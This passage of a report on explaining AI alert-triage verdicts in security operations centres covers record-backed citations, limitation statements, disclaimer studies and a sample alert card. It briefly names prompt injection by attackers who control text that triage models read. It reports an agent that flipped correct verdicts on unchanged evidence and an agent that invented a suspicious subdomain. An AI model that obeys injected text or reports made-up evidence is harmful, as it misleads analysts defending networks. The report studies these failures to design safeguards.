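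In Tsegai and colleagues' triage experiment, one agent design reviewed its own verdicts and changed 95 of them. It corrected 16 errors and turned 79 correct verdicts into errors. In 74 of the 95 cases, it retrieved no new record, so it used the same evidence to justify opposite conclusions. An analyst who saw only the final text would not know how easily the verdict had changed.

An explanation written after a verdict cannot be the reason for it. *Explaining the ‘why’* (Mountrouidou and Hung, 2025) describes a feature at the security company Expel that writes an explanation after an analyst has decided that an alert is benign. The analyst can use, edit or discard it. This saves writing and can gather the supporting evidence in one place, but a later reader may mistake the text for the analyst's reasoning, so it should carry a label like "Summary written after the decision".

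### Tying each sentence to a record

The most practical protection is to require a record for every factual sentence. Applied to a draft explanation for FIN-207, the rule gives:

| Draft sentence | Record | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "FIN-207 contacted one outside address every 60 seconds." | Flow records | Keep |
| "The timing rules out ordinary software." | Flow records, but they do not support the conclusion | Delete |
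| "The address belongs to a known attacker." | None | Delete |
| "Malware made the connections." | None | Replace with "No record identifies the program" |

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, automated much of this for money-laundering alerts. Their system gives each record an identifier and supplies the language model with a small set of them. The model must cite these identifiers and list contradictory or missing evidence separately. A checker rejects invented citations and numbers that do not match the records, and the model tries again. The full system also changes or removes key evidence to see whether the verdict and explanation respond. Torres and colleagues tested three versions on synthetic data:

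| Test | Model alone | With supplied records | With evidence changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited record exists | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| It contains the facts in the sentence | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| The explanation responds properly when a key record is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |

The results fall from row to row because each test is stricter than the one before. A citation can be real and accurate but still be what the researchers call "decorative", meaning that the verdict would have been the same without it. Even the last test is lenient, because part of it is whether the model stops citing a record that is no longer there, which the checker forces it to do anyway.

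Tsegai and colleagues built citations into a system of several agents. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, citing entries in a log that no agent can overwrite. Another sees the evidence but not the first agent's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third decides or asks for more evidence. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the common designs. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the common designs sent at most 14.0%. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may perform worse on new ones. The low miss rate also does not prove that the cited entries produced the verdicts.

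Even with citations, attackers can influence the output of these models, because they control some of the text the models read. This is called prompt injection, and *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists it among the risks of such systems.

The card for an alert as simple as FIN-207's may not need a language model. Ordinary software can fill in a fixed sentence from the records: "1,440 connections to one outside address in 24 hours, 60 seconds apart; no record identifies the program." A fixed sentence cannot invent an attacker, as a language model might. Mountrouidou and Hung rejected templates as too vague or too rigid, which is a fair objection for complicated alerts.

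### Whether reasons improve analysts' decisions

Rajhans tested four styles of explanation on 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, and every alert came with an AI's recommendation. One of the styles, the combined one, showed a confidence bar and let participants open a short rationale.

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | "Trust calibration" (0–100) |
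|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence plus rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The gain from 65% to 82% is large and, according to Rajhans, statistically significant, but the difference between the counterfactual and combined styles was not significant. With four tasks per style, each percentage is based on 96 decisions, so the top two styles differ by about four correct answers.

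The study had no arm without an explanation, so it cannot show whether any style beats a bare recommendation, or whether confidence alone made decisions worse. The "trust calibration" figure comes from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so it does not show whether their trust was justified. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted the text uncritically, but did not report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, which would have measured this directly.

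*ContextBuddy* tested an assistant that selects which alert features to show. None of its 13 participants were SOC analysts, and only one had used an intrusion detection system before. They classified four alerts in each condition. They were right 65.4% of the time with every feature on screen and 86.5% with only the features the assistant had selected, a difference of 11 correct answers out of 52. Seven of those 11 came from one type of alert, false positives with low confidence. SHAP explanations seem to have been available in both conditions, so the improvement probably came from showing less information and not from adding a reason, which is a narrower result than the paper's charts suggest. Accuracy returned to 65.4% when participants could switch back to the full set of features, but this condition always came last and they may have been tired.

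PROVEX has not had even a small trial of this kind. Dhanuka and Rastogi compared a raw alert with an explained one themselves and drew on informal feedback from peers. They did not run a formal study with analysts or build the planned dashboard. Their removal tests are evidence that the explanations were faithful, but not that analysts would trust them appropriately or work faster.

Eriksson and Grov showed SHAP and LIME explanations to ten people who worked in or supported a SOC. Participants found the explanations useful for deciding where to look, and one said they highlighted values he or she would never have thought to check. But participants did not consider the explanations sufficient for making a decision, and many wanted to know more about how the model worked.

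Only one of these tools was in daily use, and analysts rarely opened its explanations. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, added SHAP charts to a system that a team of 11 analysts used to check files for malware. Over 79 days spanning the change, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 for further work. They opened the older explanation in two of the nine cases promoted before the change and the new one in two of the eight promoted after it. Only one analyst answered the survey.

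The researchers conclude that the tool did not improve accuracy, but their evidence is thin because they compared how often analysts agreed with the classifier in the four cases where someone had opened an explanation. The finding that analysts rarely used the tool is firmer, and it has several possible causes. The chart was inside a collapsible menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. Analysts could also inspect the suspicious file itself, which was often quicker than working out why one of several detectors had flagged it.

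The charts were more useful to the people who maintained the classifier, because their job was to find its mistakes. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three said that the tool lacked a confidence figure and that this made the model's output hard to judge.

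## Limitation statements: what they should say and whether they work

A limitation statement is a sentence on the card that names something the verdict does not cover or the detector could not check. It is meant to stop the analyst from reading too much into an accurate reason. For example, the 60-second rhythm given as a reason for FIN-207's verdict covers only what the detector could read. An analyst may take it as proof of malware on the workstation, although no record shows which program made the connections.

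### Limitation statements, disclaimers and low confidence

Three other kinds of text look similar but have different uses:

| Text | Kind | What an analyst learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| "No endpoint records: this does not show which program made the contacts." | Limitation statement | Which question is still open on this alert |
| "Chance of malware: 40%" | Confidence | How often alerts like this prove real |
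| "AI can make mistakes." | General disclaimer | Nothing about this alert |
| "For informational purposes only." | Legal notice | What the vendor does not promise |

Okta's model card for its security agent mixes useful limitation statements with generic ones. The useful ones include a warning that recommendations are worse for new kinds of attack if the right response is not on a predefined list. The card also warns that the model may produce incorrect information, which is true of any language model, and opens with a notice that model cards are for informational purposes only. Under "Other" risks, it still has what looks like the template's example text, "susceptibility to prompt injection, generating insecure code", so a reader cannot tell whether Okta considered those risks or forgot to fill in the field.

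Low confidence is the easiest thing to confuse with a limitation. Suppose the SOC calibrated FIN-207's 40% confidence on cases that the detector scored from flow records and DNS logs alone. The 40% then already reflects the lack of endpoint records, so an analyst who lowers it to 20% because of the limitation statement counts the same gap twice. The statement should show which evidence could raise or lower the 40%.

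A gap in the DNS logs would be different because the detector normally reads those logs, so the 40% comes from cases with more evidence than this one. The statement should then warn analysts about the number itself: "DNS logs are missing from 02:00 to 05:00 UTC, so the 40% may not apply."

### Five kinds of limitation

| What the statement limits | Example for FIN-207 | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
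| Data seen | No endpoint records: this does not show which program made the contacts. | Examine the workstation |
| Time covered | Records start at 09:00 UTC on 3 November: the contacts may have begun earlier. | Search older flow records |
| Meaning of the class | "Regular outbound connections" describes timing, not intent. | Find out who runs the outside address |
| Systems the detector was trained on | Training data included no finance workstations. | Compare FIN-207 with others in the department |
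| Known failure cases | Telephone software has caused false alarms with this rhythm. | Check whether FIN-207 runs it |

Software can work out the data and time limits for each alert, but a person has to write the limits on meaning, one sentence for each class. The last two kinds of limit depend on the detector's developers and the SOC keeping good records, because FIN-207's own traffic doesn't show what the training data lacked or which past alerts were mistakes.

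### Four tests of a good statement

A limitation statement is worth its place on the card if it passes four tests:

1. It is true of this alert. The gap exists for this machine and this period.
2. It is specific. It names the missing evidence and the conclusion that the gap leaves open.
3. It is checkable. The analyst can confirm the gap and knows where the missing evidence might be.
4. It can change the next step. At least one possible answer would lead the analyst to do something different.

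Several plausible sentences for FIN-207 fail at least one test:

| Sentence | Problem |
|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes." | True of every alert, and gives the analyst nothing to check |
| "Data may be incomplete." | Does not name the data, and "may" suggests that nobody looked |
| "This detector does not read email records." | Specific, but email records are unlikely to change what the analyst does about these connections |
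| "No endpoint records." | Leaves the analyst to work out why that matters |
| "No endpoint records: this does not show which program made the contacts." | None |

The last sentence passes because FIN-207 has no endpoint recording software, which the analyst can confirm in the SOC's inventory. The analyst could identify the program by examining the workstation, and could close the alert if it turns out to be approved monitoring software.

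Rajhans recommends pointing out a model's blind spots with sentences such as "Training data did not include this device type." That sentence is specific, and software can check whether it is true, but it doesn't tell the analyst what to do next. Adding "compare with similar devices" would fix this. Rajhans also suggests "80% likelihood of threat, but no prior lateral movement detected", which is riskier. Lateral movement is an attacker's spread from one machine to others, and failing to detect it is evidence against an attack only if something searched for it. If nothing did, the sentence presents a limitation as reassuring evidence.

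Practitioners have asked for statements of this kind. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* draws on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organisations to set out 11 criteria for a good report on a security alert. One is an accurate description of the event that makes its assumptions and constraints explicit. One interviewee said that when these are unclear, it is hard to judge whether anyone has really understood the situation. Another is a clear boundary around what the analysts examined, so that someone else can take over from there. The paper's checklist also covers whether any checks requested from the recipient are "realistically feasible", which is close to the third test.

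The study is good evidence of demand for limitation statements, but it did not measure whether they improve decisions. It covered full reports rather than alert cards, and some interviewees came from the researchers' own company and its partners. It also suggests that people may disagree about whether a statement is good enough. Two experienced reviewers applied the checklist to ten real reports, and the researchers considered their agreement acceptable for just over 60% of the items.

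### The argument that limitation statements reduce overtrust

The case for limitation statements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers infer more than a verdict claims.
2. Naming the gap corrects the inference.
3. One sentence costs little time.
4. Therefore, limitation statements reduce overtrust.

The argument also implicitly assumes that analysts will keep reading limitation statements after seeing hundreds of them, and that the statements will reduce reliance on wrong verdicts more than on correct ones.

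### Whether readers infer too much

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment relevant to the first two premises. It recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers and, for items in groups that the AI handled badly, a short description of its accuracy. Each condition had 25 participants per task.

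The researchers told everyone with the AI that it was 90% accurate, but fixed its answers so that its accuracy varied widely:

| Items | Number | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 20 | 19 |
| First weak group | 5 | 2 |
| Second weak group | 5 | 1 |

In the bird task, the second weak group consisted of two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did significantly worse on these birds than people with no AI. They seem to have applied a general accuracy figure to cases it did not fit. An analyst might make the same mistake by applying the overall accuracy figure for "command-and-control beaconing" alerts to an alert about a program nobody has identified.

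The same thing did not happen with the satellite images. People could label those correctly about 90% of the time on their own, and they noticed the AI's mistakes without help. Readers therefore infer too much mainly when they cannot see the problem for themselves. FIN-207 is more like the woodpecker case, because an analyst looking at the same flow records as the detector will not find the missing program there.

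### Whether naming the gap corrects the inference

General warnings have a poor record. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. Half of the students saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Those who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

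The warning may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight people usually give advice, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. An analyst who already trusts a detector might respond differently.

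*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same wording on a very different task. In the first experiment, 603 people read either a one-sided article on economics written with ChatGPT or an unrelated one. The disclaimer affected neither people's trust in AI-generated text nor the article's influence on their opinions. A longer passage explaining why AI can be wrong lowered general trust, but the article still influenced people about as much.

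In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. This is only indirect support for making limitation statements specific, because a correction gives the reader the right answer, whereas a limitation statement only identifies a question that someone still has to answer.

The best result for a fixed disclaimer comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 online workers answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice. For a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not have complete information about their situation.

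These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% | 0.2 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 0.05 |
| Rate of following correct advice ÷ rate of following wrong advice | 1.17 | 1.62 | 0.04 |

The change is in the right direction for both kinds of advice, which is unusual. But with the bean jars, the ratio did not change significantly on any of three definitions of following advice. Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions, so they made 12 comparisons on this ratio, and this was the only significant one. If no intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant almost half the time.

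Descriptions of specific weaknesses, which are closer to limitation statements, did somewhat better. When Cabrera and colleagues told people how unreliable the AI was on woodpeckers, those people did significantly better on woodpeckers than people who saw only the AI's answers. There was no significant gain in the other five groups where the AI was weak. In the review and bird tasks, people given the descriptions were more accurate overall than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without descriptions. With 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

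A precise limitation statement can still fail, as the fake reviews show. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a reader who reversed every answer from an AI that is right 20% of the time would be right 80% of the time. Yet people who saw the AI's low accuracy did no better on those reviews than people who did not. The researchers suggest that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI, which is a good reason to pair a limitation with a next step.

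*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where an AI tends to fail looked more promising. That seems fair overall, but the review also says that the descriptions of AI behaviour improved error checking in all three tasks, which overstates the results.

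### Repetition and habituation

Most of these experiments showed people a warning only a few times. An analyst might see the same sentence 50 times in a shift, and research on security warnings suggests that attention falls quickly with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures.

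Some of that decline is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to read a familiar sentence. More worryingly, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning out security warnings* that people heeded permission warnings much less over the course of three weeks. The decline was much slower when the warnings changed in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of such changes at 20%.

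According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), people who get used to ignoring warnings in one setting may also ignore them in similar settings, though their attention recovers after a break. If every card carries a useless disclaimer, analysts could learn to skip a useful limitation statement in the same place.

Familiar warnings can retain some effect. In experiments reported in *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior Across Different Scenarios*, fraud warnings still slowed people's routine responses to mobile payments, most of all when the risk was medium. This suggests that a warning may matter most when the right choice is unclear, although people who respond more slowly do not necessarily make better decisions.

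Cards should vary in content, with each limitation statement shown only when it is true of the alert. Changing their appearance would be a poor solution for a SOC, because analysts work faster when each item is always in the same place. A limitation that applies to every alert from a detector belongs in the analysts' training and the detector's documentation. FIN-207's statement would not appear on the card of a workstation with complete endpoint records, so an analyst who sees it can infer that some records are missing.

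If limitation statements appear only on some cards, a blank field on the others could look like a guarantee. In the review and bird tasks, people who saw descriptions on the weak groups tended to rely more on the AI for the other items, though the difference from people with the AI alone was not clearly significant. The extra reliance helped them because the AI was 95% accurate on those items. The limitation field on a card should read "No gaps found in flow or DNS records" if the software checked and found none, and "Coverage not checked" if it did not.

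### What one sentence costs

A limitation statement takes very little time to read. FIN-207's has 12 words, which take about three seconds at an ordinary reading speed, or ten minutes over 200 alerts. Bo and colleagues found that the disclaimer added little to the time people spent on the advice. By contrast, making people work out the advised answer themselves nearly doubled the relative time on the bean jars.

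Acting on the statement takes much longer than reading it. If 20 of those 200 alerts lead to a ten-minute check, the analyst spends another 200 minutes. The third premise is therefore true of reading the statement but not of the checking it is supposed to encourage, and if analysts spend no time beyond reading it, it has probably not led them to check anything.

### Caveats that lower trust in correct verdicts

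A warning can reduce overtrust by making people trust everything less. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting words for which the language model's uncertainty was high. On the logic questions, participants rejected 62% of wrong advice instead of 44%, but they followed only 52% of correct advice instead of 66%. The drop in following correct advice was not statistically significant, but a drop of that size would cancel much of the benefit.

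Whether a caveat helps depends on which verdicts it is attached to. Suppose a detector calls 100 alerts benign and is wrong about five of them. Its endpoint records are missing for 20 of the 100 alerts, and those 20 include four of the five errors. Suppose also that any caveat leads analysts to reject an extra 10% of the verdicts that carry it, whether or not they are correct:

| | General caveat on all 100 | Statement on the 20 with missing records |
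|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks caught | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Extra false alarms | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| False alarms per extra attack caught | 19 | 4 |

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the general caveat does more harm than good, but the specific statement is worthwhile. Analysts in the example are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, so the benefit comes entirely from putting the statement where errors are more common.

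That advantage depends on the gap being related to errors. If only one of the 20 verdicts with missing records were wrong, the specific statement would also cause 19 false alarms for each extra attack caught. A SOC can investigate a random sample of alerts with and without each kind of gap to see which gaps are related to errors.

A disclaimer may also increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people, some of whom took disclaimers as a sign that an AI was honest and aware of its limits. The survey is weak evidence because participants rated for themselves how much a disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw none still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for those who saw one in a banner at the top.

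### Whether a warning shifts the blame

Analysts may reasonably suspect that limitation statements exist to protect the vendor or the SOC's managers. If an analyst closes FIN-207's alert and it turns out to be an attack, a manager can point to the sentence about missing endpoint records.

Courts have not treated warnings as a reliable way to avoid responsibility. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading advice, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also report that courts penalised lawyers for filing citations invented by AI, because the lawyers had a professional duty to check them. None of these cases concerns a SOC, but an analyst's position is closer to the lawyers' than to the airline customer's.

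The lawyers could have looked up the citations, but an analyst with three minutes per alert and no access to FIN-207 cannot find out which program made the connections, so it would be unfair to blame the analyst. The SOC should show a limitation only if someone has the access and time to act on it, and should name that person or team when it is not the analyst. Similarly, practitioners in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* wanted clear limits because these make it easier to hand over a case early without going beyond one's role.

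### No trial in a SOC

No published trial appears to have tested limitation statements on their own in a SOC. The closest experiment, by Rajhans, compared four styles of explanation, but no comparison added or removed a limitation statement. In the Microsoft phishing trial, analysts given accurate overall error rates still missed many attacks wrongly labelled benign, but the trial did not test limitation statements about individual emails.

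It is therefore plausible but unproven that limitation statements reduce overtrust in SOCs. A benefit is most plausible when the analyst cannot see the gap and has a practical way to fill it, as with FIN-207. There is much less reason to expect a benefit from a fixed sentence on every card.

### Generating statements from coverage checks

A SOC cannot ask someone to write a new sentence for every alert, but software can choose from a set of prepared ones. Chowdhury and Tanvir recommend replacing a lone confidence score with categories such as "data missing", "out-of-distribution" (unlike the training data) and "conflicting signals". A SOC can connect each category to a check and a sentence:

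| Check | Result that triggers a statement | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the machine in the endpoint software's inventory? | No | No endpoint records: this does not show which program made the contacts. |
| Did the DNS logs arrive for every hour of the window? | Three hours missing | DNS logs missing from 02:00 to 05:00 UTC: the 40% may not apply. |
| Did the training data include this type of device? | No | Detector not trained on payment terminals: compare with similar terminals. |
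| Does the alert match a known failure case? | Yes | Telephone software has caused false alarms with this rhythm: check whether it is installed. |

Each sentence needs to match both the verdict and the gap. On a phishing alert, missing endpoint records might make it unclear whether someone ran the attachment, so the FIN-207 sentence would make no sense there. A SOC with ten classes and six kinds of gap needs at most 60 sentences, and many combinations will not matter.

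The checks can be wrong too. If the inventory is out of date, the card may show records as missing when the analyst can see them, and a few such mistakes could make analysts ignore the field. The software can reduce this risk by also searching for recent records from the machine before it shows the sentence. If the inventory and the search give different results, the card should show "Endpoint coverage unclear".

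Attackers could also exploit the checks. Chowdhury and Tanvir warn that attackers may try to make analysts ignore a detector at a critical moment. An intruder who disrupts the DNS logs could trigger a statement that casts doubt on a correct alert. Missing data alone should therefore never change a recommendation from "escalate" to "close".

### Choosing one statement when several apply

FIN-207's alert has several limitations, and a card that listed them all would be hard to read. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI's weaknesses be actionable, simple and limited to those that are common or have serious consequences. The SOC can make this more precise by estimating how much each missing check would improve the decision:

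value of a check = expected cost of the best action now − expected cost of the best action after the check

If a missed attack again counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, escalating FIN-207 has an expected loss of 0.6. The analyst could instead start with the endpoint check from the earlier example, which finds 90% of such malware and never flags harmless software. If the check finds malware, the analyst escalates a real attack and there is no loss. If it finds nothing, the analyst closes the alert. The overall chance that malware is present and the check misses it is 4%, so the expected loss is 0.4. The check is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 false alarms, before subtracting the time it takes. If a false alarm wastes an hour, the check is worthwhile if it takes less than 12 minutes.

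Suppose a search of the sign-in logs would find only 20% of such malware:

| Missing check | Chance of malware if it finds nothing | Best action then | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint records | 6% | Close | 0.2 |
| Sign-in logs | 35% | Escalate | 0 |

The sign-in search has no value for this decision because the analyst would escalate whatever it found, though it could help the investigator later. The card should therefore show the statement about endpoint records and put the other behind a link such as "1 more limitation".

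A statement that casts doubt on the probability should come before all of these, because the calculation depends on that probability. If part of the DNS logs were missing, FIN-207's card should show that first.

The same calculation shows that missing endpoint records can matter more on an alert that looks safer. At a 5% chance of malware, the card would recommend closing the alert, with an expected loss of 0.5. The endpoint check would reduce that loss to 0.05, so the check is worth 0.45, more than twice its value for FIN-207. Limitation statements can therefore be more useful on alerts that an analyst is about to close than on the alarming verdicts SOCs may be tempted to save them for.

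## A complete card, and how to test whether it works

The analyst handling FIN-207's alert needs to know what happened, what to do next and what is still unknown. The complete card shows these immediately and puts the rest behind a link.

### The FIN-207 card

**Shown at once**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Workstation FIN-207: regular outbound connections to one outside address, every 60 seconds; cause not identified |
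| Recommended action | Escalate for investigation. Chance of malware: about 40% (this SOC escalates above 9%) |
| Similar past alerts | 12 of 30 were real attacks |
| Limitation | No endpoint records: this does not show which program made the contacts. |
| Next step | Tier 2: examine FIN-207 and identify the program. Leave it connected for now. |

**Opens on request**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible causes | Command-and-control malware, or legitimate automated software |
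| Evidence | 1,440 connections in 24 hours, with a link to the flow records |
| Basis of the 40% | Test result, corrected for a live base rate of 2% |
| Sources used | Firewall flow records and DNS logs, both complete; address log for the workstation's name |
| Not collected | Endpoint records |
| Not read by this detector | Sign-in logs, email records |
| Observation window | 3 November 2026, 09:00 UTC, to 4 November 2026, 09:00 UTC |
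| Scored | 4 November 2026, 09:07 UTC |
| Version | Beacon detector 4.2.1, configuration 118 |
| Last validated | 14 September 2026, on 300 live alerts |

The description comes first because "escalate" means little until the analyst knows what to escalate. A real card would also print the outside address in the description, with a button to copy it. The limitation sits directly above the next step because that step would supply the missing information.

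The original label, "command-and-control beaconing", and the raw score of 0.97 belong in the audit record, where an engineer tracing a mistake can find them.

The link to the flow records lets the analyst check the evidence quickly. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues recorded one case in which the agent invented a suspicious subdomain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

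Elastic uses a shorter layout in its own SOC. It starts with the verdict, a confidence percentage and a reason of at most 50 words, followed by a summary of one or two sentences. Elastic prompts the language model to write for an analyst who has five seconds, with "no hedging". Its analysts had stopped reading the long summaries from an earlier version, so Elastic had good reason to keep the layout short. But a model told not to hedge may also leave out an important limitation.

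### What analysts asked for

The best evidence on layout comes from *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short summary, indicators such as a known malicious domain, and clear next steps before anything else. One said long explanations of the algorithm slowed them down. A SOC manager said a percentage would mean more "if I have some context about how that percentage was generated", so FIN-207's card shows the 12 of 30 past alerts without a click. Senior staff and those who write reports wanted to know which model had produced an explanation, and when. The card keeps those details in the second layer.

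Interviewees rarely mentioned using the "prediction uncertainty" field during triage. This is a reason to keep the uncertainty statement brief, but it does not show that analysts decide equally well without it. The same study found that participants would accept output from a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. Such people could easily place too much trust in a wrong output if its explanation is well written.

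Rastogi and colleagues propose showing each tier of analysts a different amount of detail. In their phishing example, a Tier 1 analyst sees the label "Spearphishing", a threat score of 91 out of 100, a short summary and an instruction to isolate the device. This initial view doesn't state any limitations, although Tier 1 analysts make the first decision and have the least time to look for them. It would be safer to vary the technical detail by tier but show everyone the main limitation.

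Another of their examples shows why a readable account still needs links to records. The account, based on three log entries, begins with "brute-force access", but the entries contain one failed password and no successful remote sign-in. It also assigns the ATT&CK technique for the Windows command shell to logs that are evidently from Unix.

The study also presents a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. The researchers built it by coding interview statements for trust and complexity and averaging the scores, so it does not measure how analysts behaved. The 20 example ratings they published do not show the fall either:

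| Complexity of explanation | Ratings | Average trust (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

The unpublished ratings may be different. Several of the "high complexity" ratings also come with quotes praising clear instructions about what to do next, although such instructions are not very complex. Some interviewees said that too much detail reduces trust, which is plausible, but the curve adds little evidence for it.

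In a pilot, the adaptive design reportedly cut triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert and mental workload by 18%. The description gives too little detail to judge these results. It says there were ten alerts, but not how many analysts took part or how the researchers assigned them to the two interfaces. The pilot also counted trust as accurate when it matched the model's confidence, so an analyst who fully believed a wrong verdict given with 97% confidence would have scored well.

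### The same alert on a poor card

Suppose the card for FIN-207 contained only "Malicious, 97%". An analyst would probably handle the alert differently from the start:

| Stage | "Malicious, 97%" | Full card |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Escalates and probably disconnects the workstation | Escalates and leaves it connected |
| Request to the investigator | "Remove the malware from FIN-207" | "Find out which program is making the connections" |
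| Investigator finds approved monitoring software | Chance of malware falls from 97% to 76%, so the case stays open | Chance falls from 40% to 6%, so the case can close |
| After 100 such alerts | About 60 were harmless, and the analyst no longer believes the number | About 60 were harmless, as the card implied |

The third row assumes, as before, that the finding is ten times as likely if the alert is harmless. The case in the last row may do the most harm, because an analyst who has learned to ignore "97%" may close the alert for the next real attack.

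Both cards lead the analyst to escalate, so a test that recorded only the first decision on this alert would find no difference between them.

### When the verdict is "benign"

Now suppose FIN-207 did have endpoint records, and they identified the program as approved monitoring software. These are the entries that would change:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Regular outbound connections by approved monitoring software, every 60 seconds |
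| Recommended action | Close. Chance of malware: about 6% (this SOC escalates above 9%) |
| Positive evidence | Endpoint records name the program; IT approved it until 31 December 2026 |
| Limitation | File not checked: this does not show whether someone altered the program. |
| Next step | If in doubt, compare the file with the supplier's original |
| Valid for | Records received by 09:07 UTC on 4 November 2026 |

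The card still gives the chance of malware. "94% benign" would be equivalent, but an analyst switching quickly between cards could read 94% as the chance of an attack. The time and the positive evidence move to the first view because the decision to close an alert depends on both.

The suggested file check would not have caught the 3CX attack, in which the supplier itself distributed the altered program.

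### A trial of the limitation statement

To test whether the limitation statement helps, a SOC could randomly assign analysts to see either the full card or the same card without that statement. Both versions would keep the next step and the list of missing records behind the link, so any difference in results would come from the statement.

Each analyst could judge 25 alerts with the same mix of verdicts as in the Microsoft phishing trial: five malicious and 20 benign, with one error of each kind. Several details would decide whether the results are useful:

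- **Real mistakes.** Bono drew all the planted "benign" errors from ten emails and the "malicious" ones from five. A few unusual emails could have influenced the result. A SOC could use many different alerts that its detector really misjudged, with experts establishing the truth from evidence the detector lacked.
- **Random order.** Analysts should meet the planted errors anywhere in the queue, so that fatigue does not affect one kind more than the other.
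- **Statements on correct verdicts too.** If limitations appeared only on mistakes, analysts would learn to use them as an answer key. They should appear on correct verdicts as often as they would in live use.
- **Unmarked errors.** Analysts should know that the detector can be wrong, but not which alerts contain planted errors.
- **A way to act.** Analysts need to be able to request the missing records, with a realistic delay. Otherwise the statement can make them more suspicious but not better informed.

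The main measure is the share of wrongly labelled attacks that analysts close. The trial also has to record false alarms and the time analysts spend on each alert, including any extra checks. Rajhans logged every case where a participant changed their initial judgement after reading an explanation. That count is more informative if it separates changes that corrected a mistake from changes that introduced one.

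The measures can then go into one figure:

cost = 10 × misses + false alarms + hours of triage

A trial that measures only misses could make the statement look useful even if it leaves the SOC worse off. Suppose the statement lowers the miss rate from 46%, the rate among informed analysts in the Microsoft trial, to 30%. In a queue of 20 benign verdicts, one of them wrong, that prevents 0.16 misses, equivalent to 1.6 false alarms under the earlier assumption that a miss is ten times as bad. If the statement also prompts four ten-minute checks, the time spent is equivalent to 0.67 false alarms, assuming as before that each false alarm wastes an hour. The remaining gain of 0.93 would disappear if the false-alarm rate on the 19 harmless alerts rose by about five percentage points.

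### How many analysts the trial needs

The required number of decisions in each group is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

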